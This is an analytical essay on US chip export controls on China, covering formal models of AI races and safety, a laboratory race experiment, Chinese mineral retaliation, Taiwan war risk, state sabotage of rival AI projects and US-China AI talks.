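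He adds that controls work better when they are narrow, and worse when the target has strong research of its own and other partners to turn to. His placement of each case is a judgment, and even in the best case, nuclear controls did not stop India, Pakistan and North Korea from building weapons. He predicts that the current controls will speed up China's push for independence and split the world's technology market. In that forecast, he gives more weight to China's research strength than to how hard some of the missing machines are to build.

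Different chip controls resemble different earlier controls. Extreme ultraviolet lithography is close to the nuclear case because it has a single supplier whose government cooperates. It is also hard to develop, as were the engines India had to wait for. The machines that bond layers of chips together are closer to encryption, because several companies sell them and American rules cover few of them.

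## Whether a lead lasts, and how rivals behave when they fall behind

India needed about twenty years to replace the rocket technology that the United States kept from it. The American lead over China in AI models is four to eight months by most measures. The value of that lead depends on the kind of race the two countries are in and on how each behaves when it is ahead or behind.

### Three kinds of race

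Many people who talk about an AI race assume that whoever builds superintelligence first would gain so much power that coming second would hardly matter. In such a race, a wider compute gap improves the leader's chance of getting there first. The leader only has to be ahead when superintelligence is built, even if by just two months, so a two-year lead that disappears before then would not help.

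In a compounding race, AI speeds up AI research, so the developer with the best models also improves them fastest. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes the pace of progress as:

pace = φ(F) × (x·K)^ε

F measures how capable the AI is, from 0 when it can automate machine learning engineering to 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. K is the developer's computing power, and x is the share it devotes to research. φ(F) is the productivity of that research, which rises as the models improve. Gan sets ε at one half, so a developer needs four times the computing power to move twice as fast, and he lets φ grow tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. With these values, a leading company takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, including about 15 to reach 0.5.

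Gan's model is about companies, but the same formula can describe a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power. If both start from 0 on the same day, the follower has covered 22 percent of the distance when the leader arrives, and it arrives about ten months later. If φ stayed constant and the leader still took 18 months, the follower would again arrive about ten months late, but it would have covered 45 percent of the distance when the leader arrived. In this model, the feedback puts the follower further behind when the leader arrives but doesn't lengthen the delay between their arrivals.

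Gan assumed the strength of this feedback and did not measure it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that its early stages are arguably visible in the work AI coding agents already do for AI developers. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These opinions concern a later stage, so they don't show how strong the feedback is now.

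If feedback is strong, the ability gap between American and Chinese models should grow, so the measured lags are a rough test of how strong it is. The 2026 evaluations show no clear widening. But half of the progress on Gan's path comes in the last three months, so a steady lag today is only weak evidence that a lead won't compound later.

In a catch-up race with no finish line, the leader keeps improving, the follower stays some months behind, and national power depends mainly on how widely each country uses the technology it has. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). As the Internet Governance Project summarises it, a country's ability to put new technologies to work across its economy matters more than inventing them first. In such a race, a wider compute gap gives the leader a slightly longer lead,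 about three months for each doubling, and more AI systems at work, which would matter more than the longer lead.

The Internet Governance Project doubts that a lead of six or nine months could decide a conflict between the United States and China. It points to the war in Iran, where American forces had better chips, aircraft and intelligence but could neither make the Iranian government surrender nor keep the Strait of Hormuz open. The war shows that better technology doesn't guarantee victory, but it is weak evidence of what a compounding lead in AI would do, since nobody has had one.

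### When a follower gives up

Economists have modelled races for decades, usually as two companies competing for a patent. The central question is whether the company that falls behind keeps trying.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, staying in the race costs 10, and the leader needs one more breakthrough. If both companies are equally likely to make each breakthrough, a follower that needs two has a 25 percent chance of winning, so it should stay. A follower that needs four has a 6 percent chance and should drop out.

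In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), research succeeds at unpredictable times and each side adjusts its effort to how far ahead or behind it is. The leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) finds the same pattern in an earlier two-stage model. By this logic, export controls that widen the gap discourage China but also let the leader relax a little.

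According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower quits if the leader is sure to stay ahead until the end, but competes hard if it has a chance of overtaking. In Andrews (2016), *Two Ways to the Top*, companies choose between a standard method, which gets more expensive as a follower falls further behind, and a "crazy" one that rarely succeeds but costs the same at any distance. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy method. Huawei's plan to stack layers of circuits because it can't buy the best lithography machines looks similar, although its engineers may not consider it a long shot.

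Laboratory tests give these models only partial support. Zizzo tested the Harris and Vickers model in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* and found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were moderately behind, and that followers did not concede as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, varied who started ahead and found that average effort was highest when players were tied, as the theory predicts.

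Patents are also an imperfect comparison because a patent stops the loser from using the invention, while a second country could still build the same kind of AI a few months later. Governments have reasons to continue that companies lack, such as defence. China doesn't appear to be giving up so far. Firms affected by the 2007 export rule filed more patents, and Beijing has been holding back Nvidia's chips while its own suppliers expand.

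### How a lead affects safety

The patent models leave out the possibility that the prize is dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) added it in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has an ability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the first AI. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The enmity e measures how much a team minds losing, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

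Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way gives it a payoff of about s − Δ, while losing gives it (1 − e)·s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if:

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)·s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or full safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 percent. Raising the lead to 0.6 cuts that chance to 25 percent, while keeping the lead at 0.2 and halving the enmity to 0.4 cuts it to 50 percent.

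The model also covers teams that know less. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's ability at random between 0 and μ, so when μ is high, abilities vary widely and skimping on safety helps a team little by comparison. The table applies their formulas to two teams with e = 1.

| Spread of ability (μ) | Disaster risk if teams know no one's ability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
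|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The risk from a race falls as the gap between rivals' abilities grows, which favours export controls because they push the two countries' abilities further apart. Risk usually rises as rivals learn more about where they stand, because a team that knows its rival is just behind has more reason to gamble on a narrow win than one that doesn't know its position. Evaluators who publish how many months China trails have given both governments more of this knowledge.

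Controls may also raise enmity. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), so a control that increases both by a quarter leaves safety unchanged.

Reducing what a loser gives up can make the leader as careful as widening its lead would. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by having the winner pledge a share τ of the prize to good causes. If teams regard those donations as a fraction d as bad as a disaster, enmity e is multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ·d). With half the prize pledged and d at 0.4, e falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and a leader who is 0.2 ahead raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.4. Without the pledge, it would need a lead of 0.32 to be that careful. The paper is about companies, and a government would find it much harder to trust such a promise from a rival.

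In all these versions, the follower never builds anything, so the risk depends only on the leader's safety. The follower still affects that risk indirectly, because fear of it makes the leader careless.

### A small gap and a large gap

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states developing superintelligence, each of which either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, it faces a 15 percent risk of losing control of its AI, a figure based loosely on expert surveys. A state that pauses avoids this risk but moves more slowly. It can still win, so "pausing" here means developing with full caution.

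Four quantities determine the choice:

- Δ is the frontrunner's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The lower it is, the more surely the advantage decides the winner.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing costs nothing to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control, measured against the benefit of a safe win, which counts as 1. Both states pay it, whoever caused the disaster.

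If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Let q be the rival's chance of winning in that case, and s the safety of a state that races, here 0.85. A state whose rival pauses will also pause if:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1

If the rival races, the state pauses only if:

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^((1 − s)/σ) − 1) × q − 1

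If W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a small advantage of Δ = 0.05 gives the frontrunner a 62 percent chance of winning, and a large one of Δ = 0.3 gives it a 95 percent chance. The table shows how high C must be before each state pauses.

| | Small advantage | Large advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | 1.0 | pauses at any cost |
| Frontrunner, if the laggard races | 6.4 | pauses at any cost |
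| Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner races | 11.3 | 17.8 |

A wider gap makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. The frontrunner has little to gain from racing when it will almost certainly win anyway. The laggard, if the frontrunner pauses, gains more chance of winning for each point of added risk when it is far behind. With a small gap, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 38 to 73 percent and adds an 11 percent risk of catastrophe, or about 3 points of winning chance per point of risk. With a large gap, racing raises its chance from 5 to 18 percent and adds a risk of under 3 percent, or about 5 points of winning chance per point of risk.

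What happens next depends on C:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Small advantage | Large advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both race | Only the laggard races |
| 3 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Only the laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |

If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If only the laggard races, it is 2.7 percent, because the laggard seldom wins. Widening the gap therefore makes the world much safer when C is 2. When C is 3, it makes the world slightly more dangerous if the two states would otherwise have trusted each other enough to pause. When C is 5, a wide gap removes the need for trust.

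Other changes make the laggard more careful. If the gap is large and the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the laggard's threshold drops from 3.9 to 2.5. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold to 1.9, because the laggard then has a fair chance of winning without cutting corners.

The model assumes that the race ends when one state succeeds, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. That seems more likely, since Chinese models are only months behind American ones. If the trailing state also finished its system and neither state changed its choice, the risk in the wide-gap case would be 15 percent instead of 2.7 percent. Two racing states that both finished would together face a 28 percent risk, so the wider gap would still help, but far less than it does when the race ends with the first success.

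Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. They argue that C is rising because governments increasingly fear losing control. Much of their evidence comes from American polls and the actions of Western governments. When the gap is wide, though, the outcome depends mainly on the laggard's C, which American polls don't measure.

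### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and told each one to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

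The player who had gone furthest received a prize of 100 points, while players earned at most 2.4 points per round. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The risk grew with their share of Unsafe rounds, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The design follows an older model, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which unsafe development is also cheaper and faster but puts only the developer who chooses it at risk.

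The results supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered before the experiment. Players whose maximum risk was 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those whose maximum was 60 percent. Players' scores on a separate test of how much risk they like to take didn't predict their choices either.

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns after the main results are known. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern is imitation. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002).

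The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent (p = 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05). When each player's first-round choice was left out, the effect was 21 percent (p = 0.113), which could easily be chance. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play instead.

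Players also weren't randomly assigned to be ahead or behind. They usually fell behind because their opponent had chosen Unsafe more often, so it is hard to separate the effect of being behind from the effect of the opponent's behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results are associations and don't show that one round's choice caused the next.

The experiment is limited as evidence about governments. Its participants were individuals playing for small sums, 44 percent of them from South Africa, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. A state has advisers, laws and years to think, and the catastrophe people fear from AI would hit everyone. The results can't be used to estimate how much less careful Chinese developers become with each month they fall behind. They do show that people with no rivalry outside the game will match an opponent's risk-taking, even when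 each faces the danger alone. That is better evidence for concern about a race in which one side openly cuts corners than for the claim that a wide lead makes the follower reckless.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Defenders of a lead answer that it leaves time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall et al.). A country that is a year ahead can spend several months on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and still finish first. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

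Gan modeled how much extra time might reduce the risk. In his baseline, three racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes that figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. The best common rule delaying all three companies by up to 12 months would reduce the chance to 47 percent. Shorter delays would reduce it less. Ending rented access might add about two months to the American lead, according to the earlier estimate, and using both months for caution would lower the chance to about 71 percent.

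In the model, delay has value only because safety researchers keep learning. If they learned nothing, slowing down would make things worse, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer before the period ended. A lead therefore has little value as time for safety if alignment is either easy or hopeless.

Several companies that are racing each other hold America's lead over China, which limits their ability to use it for caution. A company two months ahead of its nearest American rival can't safely take six months for caution, however far behind China is. Gan calculates that a racing company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative danger by 8.3 percentage points, while companies bound by a common rule would accept it for a reduction of 0.25 points. Without any limit on the delay, the best common rule would lengthen the period from 18 months to 69. When one company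 slows down alone, its rivals slow down less than it does, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit.

The current American arrangement doesn't solve this. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, even a rule that made every company use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent would leave a 54 percent chance of catastrophe, partly because the companies would race harder with their remaining computing power.

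Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the government wants to use the lead for safety. The Trump administration has declared that it aims for "global AI dominance" but, in their judgment, has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They cite the president's resistance to calls for a slowdown and cuts in 2025 that affected federal AI staff, including safety staff. A later administration could decide differently. But the clearest case of Washington choosing to give up some of its lead is its approval of H200 sales to China, which it granted for commercial reasons.

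A related argument is that trying to get ahead uses up the time a lead is supposed to provide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, starts from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which AI development is safe as long as a developer's most capable system stays within the range the developer can handle safely. When the system is about to leave that range, the developer has to hold back, and a lead gives it time to do so. But if companies develop AI twice as fast, they have half as long to use each generation for safety research before the next one replaces it, so they know less about safety at every level of capability.

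This objection is stronger against speeding up at home than against export controls. A control lengthens the lead by slowing the follower, and American companies can keep their pace or even slow down. The objection applies to controls only if they come with a push to speed up, as they have under an administration that wants to remove regulatory barriers to winning.

Whether the controls make China less careful depends partly on whether Beijing thinks it is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in its public behaviour, but worry that American talk of a race could change that behaviour. If China is mainly trying to catch up and put AI to wide use, it has less reason to gamble on a dangerous system to overtake the United States. Its developers would still have commercial reasons to skimp on testing, as American developers do, and the controls would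 leave them fewer chips to test with.

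## Retaliation and the risk of escalation

A country that falls behind can try harder, take more risks or give up, but it can also withhold goods that the leader needs. China makes almost all of the world's gallium and refines most of its rare earths, and American companies can't quickly replace either.

### How one control leads to another

A country that loses access to a foreign good learns that the supplier is willing to cut it off. It tries to make the good itself, and it looks for something the supplier buys from it and can't easily get elsewhere. If it restricts that export in return, the supplier learns the same lesson and looks for other sources.

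How much a cut-off hurts depends on how well the buyer has prepared. Roughly:

damage = m × (T − S)

m is the loss per month, T is how many months the buyer needs to find a replacement, and S is how many months its stocks last. If a shortage of magnets costs $1 billion a month, new plants take 36 months to build and stocks last 6 months, the buyer loses $30 billion. A buyer that has doubled its stocks and is halfway through building the plants loses only $6 billion. The threat weakens as the buyer prepares, so a country that wants to keep its leverage has a reason to hinder those preparations.

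China has given itself legal powers to retaliate. *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (China Money Network, 2026) summarises six Chinese decrees that the US government warned companies about on 30 November 2026. Under Decree 834, Beijing could punish a company for auditing its supply chain or moving away from a single Chinese supplier. Decree 839 takes a similar approach to critical minerals. Decree 835 covers companies that obey foreign rules Beijing considers unjustified, so a company that refuses to ship a chip because of the American controls could face lawsuits or lose assets in China.

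The warning comes from one side of the dispute, and China has used these powers sparingly so far. Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026), which carries the American fact sheet, reports that China invoked Decree 835 in May and August 2026, both times to stop people from helping European Union investigations. Neither case involved chips.

Washington is preparing too. In July 2025 the Defense Department guaranteed a ten-year minimum price to MP Materials, which runs the only large rare earth mine in the United States. Governments did not offer new mines this protection after the price spike that followed China's 2010 quotas.

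### What China has restricted since 2023

In July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium, used in radar and power chips, and germanium, used in fibre optics and infrared lenses. The announcement came days after the Netherlands published its limits on chipmaking tools. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, the first month of the new rules, but shipments resumed as officials granted licences.

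China took a harsher step on 3 December 2024, banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and tightening checks on graphite. BIS had released its controls on memory and more chipmaking tools the day before. The US Geological Survey had estimated a few weeks earlier that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cut American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. That figure is a poor guide to the effect on weapons makers, who use small amounts but can't do without them. Some of the banned minerals still got through, and Reuters found in 2025 that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico had jumped after the ban began.

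China's controls on rare earths proved far more powerful. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began requiring licences for seven rare earth elements and magnets containing them. China's magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year before, and Ford shut a car factory in Chicago for a week. In June the two governments agreed that China would speed up licences. Washington then lifted restrictions on chip design software that it had imposed in May, and in July it allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 again. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the H20 sales were part of the deal over magnets.

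On 9 October 2025 China added five more elements to its export controls and claimed authority over foreign products containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. When he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month, China agreed to suspend the October measures for a year, before most of them had taken effect, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule.

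Beijing kept its other export controls. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund notes that general licensing requirements and the ban on exports to American military users remain.

### Telling chip controls from tariffs

Timing gives the best clue to why China imposed each measure.

| Chinese measure | What came shortly before | Likely cause |
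|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licences, July 2023 | Dutch limits on chipmaking tools | Chip controls |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US, December 2024 | American controls on tools and memory | Chip controls |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | American tariffs | Tariffs |
| Wider rare earth controls, October 2025 | The Affiliates Rule, during tariff talks | Both |
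| Licences for legged robots, November 2026 | American robot limits in July, the remote access rule two weeks earlier | Unclear |

The December 2024 ban is the clearest response to chip controls, although Trump, then president-elect, had threatened China with a new tariff about a week earlier. The October 2025 measures are the hardest to attribute to a single cause, because they came ten days after the Affiliates Rule extended American restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries and three weeks before a summit at which Beijing wanted lower tariffs.

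The two measures that were most clearly responses to chip controls did little measurable harm, and the most disruptive one followed tariffs, which partly supports defenders of the controls. Critics can argue that Beijing built its licensing system while responding to chip controls and could then use it in any dispute. However, China had passed its export control law in 2020, so it would probably have had some such system anyway.

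A tariff can weaken chip controls when the United States and China negotiate over both together. China restricted magnet exports because of tariffs, but the concessions it received in return included access to chip design software and the H20.

### After the remote access rule

The rule on rented computing power gave Beijing a new reason to retaliate. On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington announced the rule, China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

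Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, for the third time that year. Xi said that disagreements the two sides couldn't resolve immediately "should be managed constructively", which NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* took as a reference to the new curbs. The Chinese account of the talks promised an action plan for stable relations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The two earlier summits, in Beijing and Washington, had extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

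On 24 November, Beijing extended its suspension of the December 2024 minerals ban to 27 January 2027. The suspension was due to end on 27 November, so Beijing could have retaliated against the United States simply by letting it expire.

The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) offers several explanations for Beijing's restraint. Xi wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, where he is likely to win a fourth term. He may trust Trump to restrain the officials who wrote the rule, especially after Trump helped Jensen Huang get his job back as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November. Beijing also wants to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that "there's still a possibility of taking action in the future", and Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China keeps a "re-escalation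 switch" in case Washington goes further.

If Beijing is waiting for enforcement, its threat could matter even if it is never carried out. Data centres have until 17 February to get licences, five weeks after the truce expires, so Commerce officials will decide how many to grant while the two governments negotiate over minerals and tariffs. Washington has also complicated those talks by announcing plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, VOA reports.

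On 30 November China announced that exports of certain legged and wheeled robots and their parts would need licences from 29 December. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives the official reason, which is that the robots have military uses such as reconnaissance. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls the controls a response to American limits on foreign robots in July. It also quotes Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, who thinks China "is systematically identifying and controlling technologies" in which its companies play a key role. If he is right, China might have imposed the controls without any particular provocation. China made 97 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, but most buyers were researchers, so the immediate damage is likely to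 be small.

### Whether chip controls make a war over Taiwan more likely

Retaliation could also be military. Ben Thompson objects that the chip ban leaves China with less to lose if a war over Taiwan destroys TSMC's factories.

The argument is stronger in relative terms, because in a war Nvidia would lose far more of its production than Huawei, which increasingly has its chips made by SMIC. If a war left Nvidia only a twentieth of its production, from plants outside Taiwan, Huawei would go from making less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia to making almost as much. The United States and its allies would still have their existing chips, several times as many as China has, but China would no longer be falling further behind.

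China still depends on Taiwan for chips. The controls cover advanced AI chips but not most of the processors in phones, computers and cars, which Chinese companies buy from Taiwanese foundries in large quantities. Much of China's AI also runs on chips made in Taiwan, including the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. A war would stop new deliveries of these chips.

That dependence shrinks if the controls succeed. If the November rule ended renting and Washington stopped smuggling, Chinese companies would have less to lose from TSMC's destruction, as Thompson fears. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the rule. The article gives no amounts, so the effect on ordinary chips is unclear.

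A second reply is that chips are a small part of any decision to attack Taiwan. China's claim to the island is decades older than TSMC, and a war would also bring sanctions, threaten the sea routes that carry China's trade and risk fighting the United States. If Beijing were willing to accept all that, the loss of a chip supplier probably wouldn't stop it. Chip sales could make an attack more likely if China's armed forces used the extra computing power to improve their chances of winning.

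Even a small effect of chip controls on the risk of war over Taiwan would matter. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would cost the world about $10 trillion. A control that raised the chance of war by a tenth of a percentage point a year would then have an expected cost of roughly $10 billion a year, and one that lowered it by as much would have an equal expected benefit. No evidence is precise enough to detect a change that small, or to show whether the controls raise or lower the risk. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Their argument is about the race as a whole, so it applies at least as much to a rush to superintelligence as to a limit on chip sales.

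### Whether a rival would sabotage AI projects

A more extreme claim is that a country facing permanent inferiority would attack its rival's AI projects. The best-known version is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it keeps control, it can threaten them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks, or threaten to. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the threat alone could stop a bid for dominance.

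A simple inequality shows what has to be true. Sabotage is worthwhile for the weaker state only if:

q × k × V > R

The weaker state has reason to attack when qkV exceeds R, where q is the chance that the rival's project would bring it lasting dominance, k is the share of that chance the attack removes, V is what the weaker state would lose, and R is its expected loss from retaliation. Suppose V is 100, R is 10 and an attack would halve the danger. A state that puts q at 10 percent would avoid an expected loss of 5 but lose 10 to retaliation, so it holds back. At 40 percent it would avoid an expected loss of 20, so it attacks. If the rival can recover quickly from backups and k is only a tenth, the attack is never worthwhile at these values of V and R.

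Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect low values. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. Bombing data centres might work better, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless research. They accept that a state might still take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

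*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. This assumes that a superpower would recognise what was happening in time and couldn't catch up more easily by copying or stealing the rival's model.

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged another country's AI project to stop it from getting ahead. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons or could do the attacker much harm in return. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, though China was then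 far weaker than it is now.

Since 2022, China hasn't behaved like a state preparing such an attack. It has restricted minerals, suspended the restrictions and kept negotiating. But its models are only months behind American ones, so it has not yet faced the situation the argument describes. A control that adds two months to the American lead would barely change q, but one that helped create a lasting American monopoly on superintelligence could raise it a great deal. The danger of sabotage would therefore be greatest if the controls achieved the most.

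### When retaliation cancels the gain

Ordinary economic retaliation has already changed American policy, and how often it does so again depends first on how concentrated China's leverage is. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China made 99 percent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony. If other countries use a fifth of the world's gallium and make 1 percent of it, their producers would have to expand twentyfold to replace Chinese supplies. Antimony ore would be much easier to get elsewhere, although China also refines much of what other countries mine.

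Concentrated supply does lasting harm only if it is slow to replace. Epoch AI expects China to lack its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If that is right, and American and allied companies can make enough rare earth magnets by 2029, Washington could tighten tool controls at little risk for at least a year or two. If the magnet plants took until 2035, China could demand relief for most of the time the tool controls matter. The United States would therefore do better to secure its minerals first, but new mines and refineries take years, and the case for chip controls is strongest if AI becomes decisive soon.

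The third condition is the lack of an agreed limit. Suppose each side answers the other's last move with one that is r times as large. The moves add up to 1/(1 − r) times the first, which is twice as large if r is one half and ten times as large if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Tariffs escalated this way in April 2025, when American rates on Chinese goods reached 145 percent and Chinese rates on American goods 125 percent within about ten days. The truce has since kept r low, but it depends heavily on two leaders and has to be renewed every few months. It has also kept the Affiliates Rule suspended, which leaves open a loophole that Washington had just closed.

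China can defeat the controls without doing much economic damage if it retaliates and wins enough exemptions. If Beijing used its minerals to get enough chips to double the share of its normal chip supply that it keeps, and still reserved most of its own market for Huawei, H might not fall. The crossover in the first example of the simple model would then come after 2.6 years instead of 5.3.

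## Effects on cooperation over AI risks

In 2025 the US government let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again as part of a deal over rare earth magnets. No deal so far has exchanged chips for a promise about how China develops AI, although both governments say people must keep control of the technology.

Critics of the controls think they make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI's dangers. When a government that is trying to hold back another country's AI also proposes limits on AI, the proposal looks like another attempt to hold that country back, because a limit that binds both sides also preserves the leader's advantage. Beijing may then reject a sensible rule because of who suggested it. Defenders think the controls help because China wants chips that the United States can grant or withhold, which gives Washington something to bargain with. Limits on AI are also easier to enforce if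 the largest systems need thousands of chips, because a few companies make those chips and inspectors can count them.

Both effects could be real. The suspicion certainly exists. After news in July 2026 that Washington wanted official talks on AI, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the offer to American fear of losing the AI race and predicted tighter controls, according to Asia Times (2026). They were right about the controls, but the Chinese government decides whether to attend talks, and it attended.

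### What happened when the two governments talked

In November 2023, a month after BIS banned the A800 and H800, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, while the October 2023 rules were still in force. A week earlier, Washington had cancelled some of Intel's and Qualcomm's licences to supply Huawei. According to China, its delegation objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

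In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. US chip controls were in force at the time, and American officials were about to release new ones on memory and chipmaking tools. Xi criticised the "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's name for guarding a few technologies closely, but still agreed to the statement. When the new controls came out 16 days later, Beijing banned mineral exports to the United States but did not withdraw from the nuclear statement. The statement was easy for both sides to accept, since it didn't require either to change its forces or let anyone check them.

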